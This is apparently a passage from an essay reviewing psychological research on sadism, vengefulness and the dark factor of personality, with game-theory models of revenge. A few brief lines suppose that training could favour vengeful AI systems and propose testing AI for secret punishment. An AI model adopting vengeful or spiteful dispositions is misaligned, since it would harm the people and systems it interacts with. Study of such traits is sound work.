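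Almost everyone scores low on these scales. In Lasko's sample, the average score for the Assessment of Sadistic Personality's statements about pleasure was 1.16, where 1 is the least sadistic answer and 5 the most. A student one standard deviation above the average would have scored only about 1.5. The "sadists" psychologists describe in experiments are therefore often people who rejected statements endorsing cruelty a little less firmly than other participants did.

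### Grinding bugs and blasting noise

Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested whether people with higher sadism scores would behave cruelly. In their first study, 71 psychology students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill were given a modified coffee grinder and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs in, force down the lid and run the machine. It made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

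About 27% of the students chose to kill the bugs, 27% to help kill them, 34% to clean toilets and 13% to endure the ice water. The odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in sadism, after controls for gender, fear of bugs and the other dark traits. Sadism didn't correlate with tolerance for disgusting things, so that tolerance doesn't explain the link between sadism and killing. But the link was no longer statistically significant when Buckels and colleagues left out the controls for gender and fear of bugs.

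Among students who scored high on sadism, those who ground the bugs reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose another job. Among low scorers, the choice made no difference. This fits the idea that sadists enjoy cruelty, but the students picked their own jobs, so those who ground bugs may have differed in other ways from those who didn't. The measure of pleasure was also loose, because it averaged ratings of "happy", "excited" and "aroused", and someone who was merely worked up might have given high ratings for the last two.

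In the second study, 71 other students played a reaction game against an opponent they believed was in another room. Before each round, both players chose how loud a blast of noise the other would hear after losing. The opponent always chose zero, so the students had nothing to retaliate for.

Among the 32 students who could deliver their blasts immediately, blast strength correlated with both sadism (0.57) and psychopathy (0.62). The other 39 had to do a boring task each time they wanted to blast their opponent, counting how often a letter appeared in nonsense text. The number of times they did this task had a correlation of 0.40 with sadism and 0.22 with psychopathy.

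The data from Buckels and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that, among people with dark personalities, only sadists will work to hurt an innocent person. With so few students, correlations of 0.22 and 0.40 are too close to tell apart, so psychopathy may matter too. When they controlled for the other dark traits, the effect of sadism narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.08). Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, that analysis included only about 27 of the 39 students.

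These blasts were also spiteful in the narrow sense if we don't count the students' enjoyment as a gain that made up for the boring task. If we do count it, a sadist who enjoys the harm enough is never spiteful in that sense.

Later research supports a link between sadism and aggression but doesn't settle what is special about sadists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis examining the relationship between everyday sadism and aggression* (Thomas and Egan, 2022) combined 48 studies of 22,179 people and found an average correlation of 0.35, which means that sadism scores account for about 12% of the variation in aggression. The link was stronger for aggression online. *Testing the distinction between sadism and psychopathy* (Bonfá-Araujo, Machado and colleagues, 2025) combined 185 studies and found that sadism and psychopathy overlap substantially.

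Lobbestael, Wolf and colleagues (2024), in *Those who (enjoy to) hurt*, had 120 people do versions of both tasks and measured their pleasure before and after each one. Only 11% felt more pleasure after grinding the bugs and 20% after blasting the noise (Dolan, 2025, *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure*). People who scored higher on coldheartedness, one component of psychopathy, got more pleasure from grinding bugs but didn't grind more of them.

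### Does the victim have to suffer?

None of these results shows that sadists enjoy the suffering itself, since they might like the noise, the aggression or the feeling of winning. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) addressed this in eight studies with 2,255 participants. Depending on the study, participants could blast someone with harsh noise or decide how much hot sauce a person who hated spicy food would have to eat. More sadistic participants did more harm and enjoyed it more. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester adds that sadistic people were often as aggressive towards innocent people as towards those who had insulted or rejected them, whereas a vengeful person would have spared the innocent.

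In one study, the experimenters told half of the participants that their noise had given the other person a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been just a little annoying. More sadistic participants enjoyed making the noise more than others did if they thought it had caused a migraine, but less if they thought it had been just a little annoying.

This is good evidence that sadists care whether the victim suffers, but it doesn't rule out a desire for power, because giving someone a migraine also shows that you can affect them. Foulkes raises the same problem for sexual crimes, where a victim's suffering is also a sign of the offender's control. To separate the two motives, experimenters could give participants a lot of control over another person but no way to hurt them, for example by letting participants choose the person's tasks. Someone who wanted only power should enjoy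 that too.

The pleasure didn't last. Soon after the act, more sadistic participants reported more negative feelings, such as sadness and anger. Foulkes notes that this held even after controlling for their earlier mood, and that nobody knows why. Chester suggests that sadists might look for another victim to make themselves feel better, but these experiments didn't follow anyone for long enough to find out.

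Lasko, whose doctoral research Chester supervised, later ran an experiment in which 220 students could earn points, protect them or take them away from an opponent. None of the four kinds of sadism she had identified predicted how often students took points, though two aspects of psychopathy did. Most students didn't think losing points hurt their opponents, rating the suffering at about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Sadists may have had no reason to take points if nobody would suffer. But sadism questionnaires may also predict behaviour less well than the earlier studies suggest.

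*Examining motivational profiles in the dark personality tetrad* (Regehr, Williams and Buckels, 2025) gives another reason for caution, because the more sadistic people in its studies may have been avoiding pleasant scenes more than seeking out suffering. In four studies, people repeatedly chose between a pleasant and an unpleasant option, usually a smiling or a frowning face that led to a matching picture. The experimenters offered varying numbers of points for choosing the unpleasant option, and more sadistic people needed fewer points to choose it. But when Regehr and colleagues measured how long people looked at the pictures, more sadistic people spent less time on the pleasant ones and no more time on the unpleasant ones. The unpleasant pictures also included guns and garbage, which have little to do with suffering.

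### Does a sadist have to feel pleasure?

Most psychologists would say that sadism requires pleasure in another's suffering. Foulkes points out that pleasure in cruelty appears in every definition of sadism and distinguishes sadism from the other three traits in the dark tetrad. Buhler, however, requires only an intrinsic preference for more suffering.

A torturer might feel nothing while torturing heretics but believe it is good that they suffer. The psychologists' definition does not count this person as a sadist. Buhler's does if they want the suffering for its own sake, because they believe the world is better when heretics are in pain, but not if they want it only as a means to save the heretics' souls and would stop if prayer worked just as well.

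Buhler's definition has an advantage here, because a torturer who wants heretics to suffer as an end in itself could be as dangerous as one who enjoys their suffering. Both would be dissatisfied to learn that a victim was only pretending to be in pain. The torturer who feels no pleasure might be harder to stop, since a conviction doesn't fade the way pleasure does. But the psychologists' definition captures a difference that matters for treatment. Foulkes describes a case study in which therapists tried to treat sexual sadism by pairing arousing images with unpleasant ones. This method could weaken a torturer's pleasure, but it wouldn't change a belief that heretics should suffer.

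Someone who loves slasher films and has never hurt anybody is not a sadist under either definition, because no one actually suffers in the films and the fan doesn't want anyone to. A questionnaire might still give the fan a high score, since one scale includes a statement about replaying favourite scenes from such films. A better test would be to tell the fan that an actor was really injured in one of the scenes. That would spoil the scene for most people, but a sadist might like it more.

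A taste for fictional violence seems to be weak evidence of sadism. Among the students in Buckels and colleagues' study who could blast the opponent freely, the strength of the blasts correlated at 0.33 with vicarious sadism, which includes enjoying violent entertainment, and at 0.57 with direct sadism. *Are everyday sadists specifically attracted to violent video games* found that more sadistic people play violent games more. They were also in a more positive mood after playing, whether the game was violent or not. The only difference in mood was that the violent game was linked to a greater reduction in their negative feelings.

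The definitions also differ on whether someone is a sadist if they enjoy videos of real accidents but would have prevented every accident if they could. Psychologists who accept vicarious sadism would say so, but Buhler would not, because the person would rather the suffering hadn't happened.

### The parts of sadism

These cases are easier to describe if we divide sadism into three parts. The first is seeking harm, which means acting to cause it for its own sake, perhaps even giving something up to do so. The second is tracking the victim's pain, so that what the person does or feels depends on whether the victim really suffers. The third is pleasure as a reward, where hurting someone feels good and so makes the person want to do it again.

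| | Seeks harm for its own sake | Tracks real suffering | Gets pleasure as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sadist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Callous robber | No | No | No, except from the money |
| Torturer who thinks suffering is good in itself | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fan of slasher films | No | No | Yes, but from fiction |
| Viewer who enjoys accidents but would prevent them | No | Yes | Yes |

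Each part needs its own test. Buckels and colleagues tested for seeking by making students work for the chance to do harm, and Chester and colleagues tested for tracking by changing what participants believed about the victim. Pleasure is harder to test for because researchers mostly have to rely on self-reports. Coldhearted people enjoyed grinding bugs more but didn't grind more of them, which suggests that pleasure and seeking can vary separately in real people, not only in invented cases.

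Tracking another person's pain becomes part of sadism when someone uses it to cause more pain or to enjoy that pain. The tracking is not cruel in itself. A nurse changing a dressing watches the patient's face for signs of pain, as a torturer would, but uses what they see to cause less of it.

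## Vengefulness: harming those who have done wrong

A vengeful person acts on a grievance, whereas sadists will often hurt people who have done nothing to them. The psychologists Stuckless and Goranson, who in 1992 published the most widely used questionnaire on vengefulness, defined vengeance as "the infliction of harm in return to perceived wrong".

Their Vengeance Scale has 20 statements, which people rate from 1 to 7. Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2018), in *Psychometric parameters of an abbreviated vengeance scale across two countries*, quote examples such as "I don't just get mad, I get even" and "Honor requires that you get back at someone who has hurt you". In the original research, the scores of people who answered twice, five weeks apart, correlated at 0.90, which suggests a fairly stable trait. More vengeful people tended to be angrier (a correlation of 0.42) and less empathetic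 (−0.33).

However, the scale measures attitudes to revenge, and people can approve of revenge without taking it. Coelho and colleagues found that their British participants scored higher than their Brazilian ones (2.77 against 2.30), although Brazil's homicide rate was 25 times the UK's. Nearly all the British participants were young women taking part for course credit, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two countries, but it is a reason not to use the scores to predict violence.

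The German Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running household survey, asks about behaviour more directly. In 2021, about 12% of respondents agreed with the statement "I take revenge if I suffer a serious wrong", choosing one of the three answers on the agreeing side of a seven-point scale. Some people probably don't like to admit to revenge, and some who agreed may have had something mild in mind, such as refusing to help the person next time. McCullough and colleagues cite research attributing 10–20% of homicides worldwide to a desire for revenge.

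### Self-defence, deterrence and desert

People also harm wrongdoers for reasons other than revenge. Suppose a farmer finds that someone has been poisoning her dogs. If she catches the poisoner with the bait and wrestles it away, she is defending the dogs, and she has no reason to keep fighting once the bait is gone. If she takes the poisoner to court so that nobody tries it again, her aim is deterrence. She would have no such reason to go to court if the poisoner were dying and nobody else would ever hear about the case, but a vengeful farmer would still want to hurt the poisoner.

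Retributivism can also require punishment that serves no practical purpose. The philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a society about to dissolve itself should first execute the last murderer in its prisons, even though the execution could not benefit the society's future. Jeremy Bentham, by contrast, held that all punishment is an evil in itself and is justified only if it prevents a greater evil.

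A retributivist and an avenger may want the same person to suffer, but they would disagree about who should punish, whom to punish and how much. A retributivist has no reason to mind if a stranger carries out the punishment, and should object if it falls on the wrongdoer's brother, as revenge sometimes does. Most retributivists also want the punishment to be proportionate to the wrong. But this limit depends on what people are thought to deserve, and Macé and colleagues point out that various belief systems have condemned sinners to eternal torment.

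Ordinary people also seem to distinguish justice from vengeance. In *Justice versus vengeance*, Ho, Crofts and colleagues developed a questionnaire about criminal punishment with two samples totalling 543 people, and their factor analysis separated attitudes to justice from attitudes to vengeance. But a single question can easily mix the two. When Coelho and colleagues shortened the Vengeance Scale, they removed the statement "Anyone who provokes me deserves the punishment that I give them", because it covers both whether the offender deserves punishment and whether the respondent does the punishing.

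### Why a vengeful temper can pay

The desire for revenge is puzzlingly common, given that revenge usually requires some sacrifice from the avenger and doesn't undo the original harm. McCullough and colleagues explain the desire as a way to deter attacks, since others are less likely to attack someone who is known to retaliate.

Suppose a raider can steal from a herder. The raider gains 2 from the theft and the herder loses 1, because the raider has more use for the animals. If the herder then retaliates, the herder loses another 1 and the raider loses 3.

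| | Raider | Herder |
|---|---|---|
| No theft | 0 | 0 |
| Theft, no retaliation | 2 | −1 |
| Theft and retaliation | −1 | −2 |

After a theft, a herder who cares only about their own payoff will do nothing, because doing nothing yields −1 and retaliating yields −2. A raider who foresees this will steal. Threatening the raider beforehand won't help, because both know the herder would have no reason to carry out the threat.

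A vengeful herder would retaliate. In the simple model of spite, giving up 1 to make someone lose 3 is worthwhile for anyone who puts a weight below −1/3 on that person's payoff, and being robbed could easily push the herder's weight that low. A raider who knows this expects −1 from raiding and 0 from staying away, so he stays away. The vengeful herder therefore ends up with 0, while the selfish one ends up with −1, and the vengeful herder never has to retaliate. The desire for revenge works as a commitment because it makes the herder willing to retaliate when it would otherwise not be worthwhile.

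A selfish herder who expected many more raids might also retaliate, since one fight could prevent several thefts. Vengefulness makes the most difference when the herder has little to gain from retaliating, for example because the raider is about to leave the region.

Some experiments support the first step of this argument, that people harm others less when they expect retaliation. In one that McCullough and colleagues describe, a critic insulted students' essays, and a day later the students could give the critic what they believed were electric shocks. Those who expected to swap places with the critic afterwards gave weaker shocks. McCullough and colleagues also cite an analysis of experiments in which pairs of people could reward or punish each other 250 times in a row. Pairs rewarded each other more if they punished more in response to the other's punishments or missing rewards, and less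 if they punished more regardless of what the other had done. This is what we would expect if deterrence works, because someone who will be hurt whatever they do has no reason to behave well.

The deterrence account also explains why people care so much about intentions. According to McCullough and colleagues, revenge is a response to evidence that someone puts too little weight on the avenger's welfare, and its function is to make that person more careful in future. Deliberately doing someone great harm for a small gain is strong evidence of putting too little weight on their welfare, while harming them by accident is hardly any evidence of it.

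### When the threat fails

A vengeful herder gains nothing if the raider can't recognise one. If the raider thinks that there is a probability *q* of retaliation, the expected payoff from stealing is

2(1 − *q*) − *q* = 2 − 3*q*

which is positive whenever *q* is below two thirds. If half of all herders are vengeful and they look just like the others, the raider will steal from everyone. Vengeful herders will then end up with −2 and selfish ones with −1, so the temper that was supposed to protect its owners makes them worse off. If three quarters are vengeful, the raider will steal from nobody, and the selfish herders will be just as safe as the vengeful ones.

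Vengeful people therefore need a reputation for vengefulness, and one act of revenge may not earn it, because people can be vengeful on one occasion and not on the next. This might be why an audience matters. McCullough and colleagues cite research showing that victims retaliate more when others have seen the provocation, especially if the onlookers suggest that the victim looks weak. When two men argue in the street, the argument is twice as likely to turn violent if a third person is present. Not every study has found such an effect.

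The commitment can also fail if both sides are vengeful. Suppose the raider treats the herder's retaliation as a fresh wrong and strikes back once, giving up 1 to make the herder lose 3. If the herder retaliates for the theft, each side now loses 4 in total, so retaliating is worthwhile for the herder only if the herder's weight on the raider's payoff is below −1. A herder with a weight of −0.5 would have deterred a raider who wouldn't strike back, but will let a vengeful one keep the animals.

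If neither of them backs down, they feud. After the theft, the herder retaliates, the raider strikes back and the herder strikes again. By then the raider is at −5 and the herder at −6, and the raider has a new grievance. Two people who knew each other's tempers would have avoided this, but a mistake may be enough to start a feud, such as the herder believing that a lost animal was stolen.

Macé and colleagues suggest that training could favour vengeful AI systems if vengefulness made other systems more likely to give in to them, which is also why the herder's temper is useful.

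### Punishing people who will never know

The deterrence account leaves open what avengers have in mind. *Revenge* (Jackson, Choi and Gelfand, 2019), a review of research across the social sciences, concludes that there is a logic to when and how people take revenge. But according to Macé and colleagues, the review also reports evidence that people don't consciously consider deterrence when deciding how to take revenge, and that they sometimes take it in ways that make no sense as deterrence.

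In an ordinary punishment experiment, it is hard to tell whether people punish for revenge or for deterrence. People will pay to punish a stranger they will never meet again, but the stranger learns about the punishment and might then behave better towards others. Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014), in *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, removed that possibility by hiding the punishment from the person who received it.

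Their experiment had three roles. A punisher and a bystander could each entrust 5 Swiss francs to a trustee, and the experimenters multiplied the money by a number from 2 to 6. The trustee then decided whether to send 0%, 25% or 50% back to one of them, while a computer decided what the other would get. The punisher then received another 5 francs and could spend any of it on reducing the trustee's earnings, at a price of 10 centimes for every 20 destroyed. In the "open" games, the trustee received a letter about any punishment. In the "hidden" games, the trustee got no letter and didn't know enough about the other amounts to detect punishment. The 111 punishers, all men, had to pass a quiz on the difference between the two kinds of game. Each played 54 games, always with different people.

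Punishers spent more on punishing unfair trustees than fair ones even when the punishment was hidden, which deterrence can't explain. General spite and envy can't fully explain it either, because hidden punishment was lower in games where the computer alone chose how much the trustee sent back, so that the trustee was just as rich but had done nothing wrong. Punishers still cared about being noticed, since they punished more often and more heavily when the trustee would find out.

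Hidden punishment was also stronger when the trustee had cheated the punisher than when the trustee had cheated the bystander. Someone who punishes only because cheats deserve it should treat the two cases alike, since the trustee did the same thing in both. The extra punishment therefore looks like personal revenge, while punishment on the bystander's behalf seems to come more from a belief about what cheats deserve. However, the evidence for hidden punishment on the bystander's behalf was weaker, and the result for the amount spent narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

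When Crockett and colleagues asked about motives, the punishers rated retribution at only 1.75 out of 5 on average, and deterrence at 3.06. People who said more strongly that they wanted to deter cheats did punish more in the open than in secret (a correlation of 0.42). But people's ratings of retribution had practically no relationship to how much they punished in secret (0.02). They may have been embarrassed, or they may not have known their own motives. Either would be a problem for questionnaires about vengefulness, which depend on people recognising the desire in themselves and admitting to it.

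The deterrence account explains why the desire for revenge evolved, so it is compatible with people punishing in secret. Krasnow and co-authors (2016) argue that a psychological mechanism can suit the conditions it evolved in and still produce behaviour that looks irrational in unusual situations. An anonymous laboratory game with secret punishments is one such situation. McCullough and colleagues make the same argument about drivers who retaliate against someone they will never see again. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to test, since any pointless act of revenge can be attributed to a modern environment. The experiment still shows that people will pay to make a wrongdoer worse off when they know that no deterrence is possible. Researchers could test AI systems for the same pattern by varying whether the target will find out about the punishment.

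### Telling the offender why

The trustees in the hidden games ended up with less money, but they can't have suffered from a punishment they didn't know about, so the punishers who spent money in those games must have been content for the cheat simply to have less. Many avengers also want the wrongdoer to know why he is being punished. In revenge stories, the hero often takes great risks to make sure the villain knows who is killing him and why, even though a villain who is about to die can't learn a lesson from it.

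The psychologist Mario Gollwitzer told the Association for Psychological Science that revenge generally has a low chance of satisfying the avenger, but that he was interested in the exceptions. He and his colleagues found that victims were more satisfied by revenge if the offender understood the reason for it, especially if the offender acknowledged this.

Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, measured what people would give up for this understanding. They paired people online and had one person in each pair divide 50 small tasks between the two for equal pay. The divider could only give the other person 40 or 45 of the tasks, but the other person didn't know that and so saw the choice as unfair. Both then received a surprise bonus of $1. The 805 people who had been given most of the work could leave the divider's bonus alone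 or cut it by 50 or 90 cents, at no cost to themselves. The experimenters varied the message that came with the 50-cent cut.

| Message sent with the 50-cent cut | Share who chose the 50-cent cut |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Your bonus has been reduced | 26% |
| It was reduced because you were unfair | 41% |
| Your partner reduced it because you were unfair | 34% |

When no message was available, 43% chose the 90-cent cut. The chance to explain lowered that share by about 17 percentage points, while the share who didn't punish at all hardly changed. Some people who would otherwise have punished severely therefore settled for a milder punishment so that the offender would know the reason. Molnar and colleagues report that a wish to improve the offender's future behavior didn't account for this.

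Molnar and colleagues also conclude that there is very little evidence of a desire merely to make offenders suffer, because telling offenders only that their bonus had been reduced made no significant difference. This seems too strong. Losing 50 cents of an unexpected bonus is a small disappointment, so the experiment offered very little to people who wanted the offender to suffer. Learning that someone thinks you were unfair may also hurt more than losing the money, as Molnar and colleagues recognise.

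*What Does Revenge Want?* (McCullough, 2015) cites Gollwitzer's research in arguing that the aim of revenge is deterrence. People can hardly learn from a punishment if they don't know what it was for, so if revenge evolved to change behaviour, we would expect avengers to want to explain the punishment. This fits with Molnar and colleagues' result if that desire no longer depends on whether the particular offender can still learn.

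### Does revenge feel good?

Many people expect revenge to make them feel better. Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert (2008) tested this with 48 students in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge*. Each student played a four-person investment game in which a computer secretly controlled the other three players. One of those players urged everyone to invest in the group but kept her own money, earning $5.59 while the students earned about $2.51.

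After the game, a third of the students could pay to reduce the other players' earnings. Of the 15 whose data the researchers analysed, 14 punished the free rider, spending 51 cents on average to take $1.53 from her. Another third couldn't punish anyone and weren't told that others could. The rest imagined punishing and predicted how they would feel.

Students who could punish the free rider rated their mood at 3.52 on average, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), while those who couldn't punish averaged 4.79. Students who only imagined punishing predicted 4.53. Ten minutes later, the students who had been able to punish were thinking about the free rider more than the others (4.33 against 2.67 out of 7). Carlsmith and colleagues think that punishing keeps people's attention on the offence, whereas people who can't punish tell themselves that it wasn't important and stop thinking about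 it.

With only 15 people in each group, the size of the effect is uncertain. We also can't tell whether people felt worse because they had punished or because the offer of punishment had reminded them of their grievance, since nearly everybody who could punish did so. And because they punished anonymously after the game, they had no chance to explain themselves to the free rider, which Gollwitzer's research suggests they would have needed to feel satisfied.

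Other research has found more pleasure in revenge. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment in which people could blast other players with noise. They then rated unfamiliar Chinese characters as pleasant or unpleasant, an indirect measure of mood. People who mostly chose to blast a player who had been picking on them gave more pleasant ratings after doing so than after blasting a player who hadn't provoked them. Medical Xpress (2016) reports research by Eadeh and colleagues in which reading about revenge worsened people's mood but could also produce positive feelings.

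A well-known 2004 brain-scan study by de Quervain and colleagues found activity in the striatum, a region involved in reward, when people punished someone who had cheated them. Crockett and colleagues point out that the striatum also responds to the prospect of distant rewards, so the activity might reflect the expected benefits of deterring cheats. The striatum sometimes responds to unpleasant events too, so the activity doesn't necessarily indicate pleasure.

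People's motives may depend more on how they expect to feel than on how they actually feel. Carlsmith and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which angry people were more aggressive if they believed aggression would make them feel better. The difference disappeared when they thought they had taken a pill that froze their mood. For these people, the extra harm was a means to feeling better, so it wasn't evidence of an intrinsic preference for harming the offender.

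### Punishing people who cooperate

People sometimes pay to punish those who have behaved well. Much of the evidence comes from public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to put into a shared pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing. When players can pay to reduce each other's earnings, they mostly punish those who contribute little, but some punish those who contribute a lot.

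In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter published results from the same game in 16 places around the world. In some places people punished almost only low contributors, while in others they punished high contributors just as much. In some groups, this punishment of high contributors cancelled out the benefit that punishment otherwise has for cooperation. It was more common in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people disapproved less of things like tax evasion.

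Punishing cooperators looks like spite, since they have done nothing wrong by most people's standards, but it could also be revenge, which requires only a perceived wrong. If players play several rounds together and don't know who punished them, a low contributor may suspect the high contributors and punish them in return. A low contributor might even resent a generous player for making everyone else look bad.

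In a 2005 experiment, Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separated some of these motives. Cooperators almost exclusively punished defectors, but defectors also punished cooperators a good deal. The researchers then made punishing cost as much as it took from the other person, so that it couldn't change the gap between them. Defectors stopped punishing cooperators, while cooperators spent even more on punishing defectors. The defectors had apparently been trying to get further ahead, like the competitive player in the simple model. That player puts a weight of exactly −1 on the other's payoff and so gains nothing from punishing at that price. The cooperators' weight on the defectors' payoffs must have been below −1, lower than that of even the most spiteful type in Levine's model.

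In Crockett and colleagues' experiment, a few people punished trustees who had returned the full 50%. Unlike people who punished cheats, they spent about the same whether or not the trustee would find out. Crockett and colleagues take this as a sign that these punishers wanted to do damage rather than send a message. Because there were so few cases, they suggest repeating the experiment in places where people punish cooperators more often.

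## Whether the dark traits share a common core

People who score high on spite, sadism or vengefulness tend to score high on the other two, although each can exist without the others. They also tend to score high on several other traits that psychologists call dark. A single underlying tendency might explain these correlations. Some people who work on AI risk hope that any dark traits in AI systems also share an underlying tendency, so that training against one would weaken the rest.

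The best-known group of these traits is the dark triad, which Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams introduced in 2002. It consists of narcissism (feeling superior and craving admiration), Machiavellianism (cynically manipulating people for gain) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Psychologists later added sadism because, according to *The Dark Tetrad*, it resembles the other three, and they called the larger group the dark tetrad. Everyone falls somewhere on the scale for each trait, so a high score is not a diagnosis.

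Spitefulness and vengefulness belong to neither group, but they overlap with both. In 2018 the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler published data on nine dark traits, including data from 1,261 German adults. Spitefulness correlated more strongly with psychopathy (0.74) than with sadism (0.59) or Machiavellianism (0.59). If a wish to hurt people held the dark traits together, we would expect spite to be closest to sadism.

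Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler proposed that all these traits express one disposition, the dark factor of personality, or D. They define it as a general tendency to maximize one's own utility while "disregarding, accepting, or malevolently provoking disutility for others", together with beliefs that serve as justifications. "Utility" includes pleasure and feelings of superiority as well as money and status. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) gives examples of such beliefs, including that the world is a competitive jungle and that other people are stupid and so deserve to be exploited. A person high in D doesn't need to hold any particular one of these, only some belief that seems to them to excuse the harm.

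This definition of D is broad enough to cover both indifference and spite. In the simple model of spite, an indifferent person gives other people's losses a weight of zero, while someone who causes losses as an end in itself gives them a negative weight. D therefore doesn't capture the distinction that matters most to people who worry about spiteful AI.

### Finding a factor in a set of correlations

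The University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* compares D to the general factor of intelligence. About a century ago, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test usually do well on others, and inferred that a general factor lay behind them all. Psychologists infer D in the same way, from the tendency of people who have one dark trait to have others.

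Suppose that a person's score on each dark trait is a mixture of D and something specific to that trait:

score = λ × D + specific part

If we scale the scores and D to have the same spread, λ is the correlation between the trait and D, which psychologists call the trait's loading. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two traits can correlate only because both depend on D, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. With invented loadings of 0.9 for psychopathy, 0.8 for spitefulness, 0.7 for Machiavellianism and 0.6 for sadism, the correlations would be:

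| | Spitefulness | Machiavellianism | Sadism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Spitefulness | | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Machiavellianism | | | 0.42 |

Researchers work in the opposite direction, starting with the six correlations and looking for four loadings that would reproduce them. This can fail, because the model requires 0.72 × 0.42, 0.63 × 0.48 and 0.54 × 0.56 to be equal. Here all three are about 0.30. If they differed by more than chance would explain, one shared factor would not account for the correlations.

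Moshagen and colleagues analysed answers from 74,477 people to 162 statements and found evidence of 14 factors. The strongest explained 27% of the variation, and each of the others explained about 3% or less. The researchers then used a bifactor model, which divides each answer into a part due to D, a part due to the specific trait and a remainder. In a shortened set of 118 statements, D accounted for 78% of the variation that the statements had in common. For the psychopathy statements alone, the figure was 92%.

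### Why a shared factor need not be a shared cause

A strong general factor can appear even when nothing influences all the traits. Suppose three unrelated characteristics produce three dark traits, and each trait depends equally on a different pair of those characteristics.

| | Lack of empathy | Quick temper | Low opinion of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vengefulness | No | Yes | Yes |
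| Machiavellianism | Yes | No | Yes |

Suppose three traits each have two independent, equally strong causes, and each pair of traits shares a different cause. Any two traits will then correlate at 0.5, and a factor analysis will find a single factor with a loading of 0.71 on every trait, although no cause affects all three. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman's theory of intelligence in 1916.

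The two explanations predict different effects of treatment. If D is a real cause, anything that lowers it should lower all three traits. If the table is right, a programme that made people more empathetic would reduce psychopathy and Machiavellianism but not vengefulness.

The best evidence that D is more than a summary comes from following people over time. The researchers invited the 1,261 German adults back after four years, and 470 completed the questionnaires again. D at the start predicted people's later scores on individual dark traits, often about as well as their earlier scores on those traits did. Changes in the traits could also be traced to changes in D. A common cause would produce these results, but so would the three characteristics in the table if they were fairly stable and sometimes changed together. The researchers did not try to change D to see what happened to the traits.

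The bifactor model is also disputed. *Measuring the dark triad*, a meta-analysis of two short questionnaires, notes that the model often fits the data best and suits the idea of a dark core, but has problems that psychometricians are still debating. One is that it is flexible enough to fit data that some other process produced. Even if D exists, its origin is unknown. Moshagen and Hilbig say an important next step is to find out why some people develop high levels of it.

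### What people say they would do

The shortest questionnaire for D, the D16, has 16 statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). A public data set contains the answers of more than 37,000 people from over 30 countries. The percentages below are not weighted to match those countries' populations.

| Statement, in brief | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| I'd like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree or strongly agree | 16.7% |
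| I'd take a punch so that someone I dislike got two | Agree or strongly agree | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.8% |
| It is hard for me to see someone suffering | Disagree or strongly disagree | 11.4% |

The statement about hell refers to "some people", and a respondent may have been thinking of a war criminal or an abusive parent. That would make the answer vengeful, so the result doesn't show that one person in six is a sadist. The size of the sacrifice is also unclear, because going to hell is the worst thing that could happen to a believer but no sacrifice for an atheist.

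The answers suggest that many of these people aren't cruel in general. More respondents agreed that they wanted to make someone suffer than disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable, so at least 4.9% must have agreed with the first statement without rejecting the second. They may want to hurt a few particular people but dislike the thought of hurting anyone else. Or they may tend to agree with whatever they read, which could produce the same pattern because agreeing is the dark answer to the first statement and the benign answer to the second.

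Careless answers matter more when few people sincerely agree. If one respondent in ten picked answers at random, 40% of that group would choose "agree" or "strongly agree", which would account for 4 of the 17 percentage points. But some people who want others to suffer won't admit it, even anonymously, and nobody knows which error is larger.

Fewer people give dark answers consistently. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every benign one, without ever choosing "strongly", would average 4 out of 5. About 3% of people who took the test on the researchers' website scored 4 or higher. That sample isn't representative either, because people choose to visit the site, and many early visitors came after reading about D in the news.

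A total score is more reliable than any single item because adding up many answers reduces the influence of unusual interpretations and careless clicks. Totals also predict some behaviour. Moshagen and colleagues let people skip a tedious task if they reported tossing two heads in a row, which nobody could check, and people higher in D were more likely to cheat. Higher scorers were also more willing to give up real money to reduce a stranger's payment further. The researchers call this second task a measure of sadism, but they designed it to identify people who want the biggest possible lead, so a merely competitive player would make the same choices.

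### Is D anything new?

Some of the overlap between dark traits may come from the questionnaires, because two tests with nearly the same items will correlate whether or not the traits share a common core. The psychopathy part of a widely used dark triad scale includes the statement "People who mess with me always regret it", which would fit equally well in a test of vengefulness. The definitions overlap too. Moshagen and colleagues describe spitefulness as a tendency to harm others "for pleasure", even at a cost to oneself, which makes sadism part of spite.

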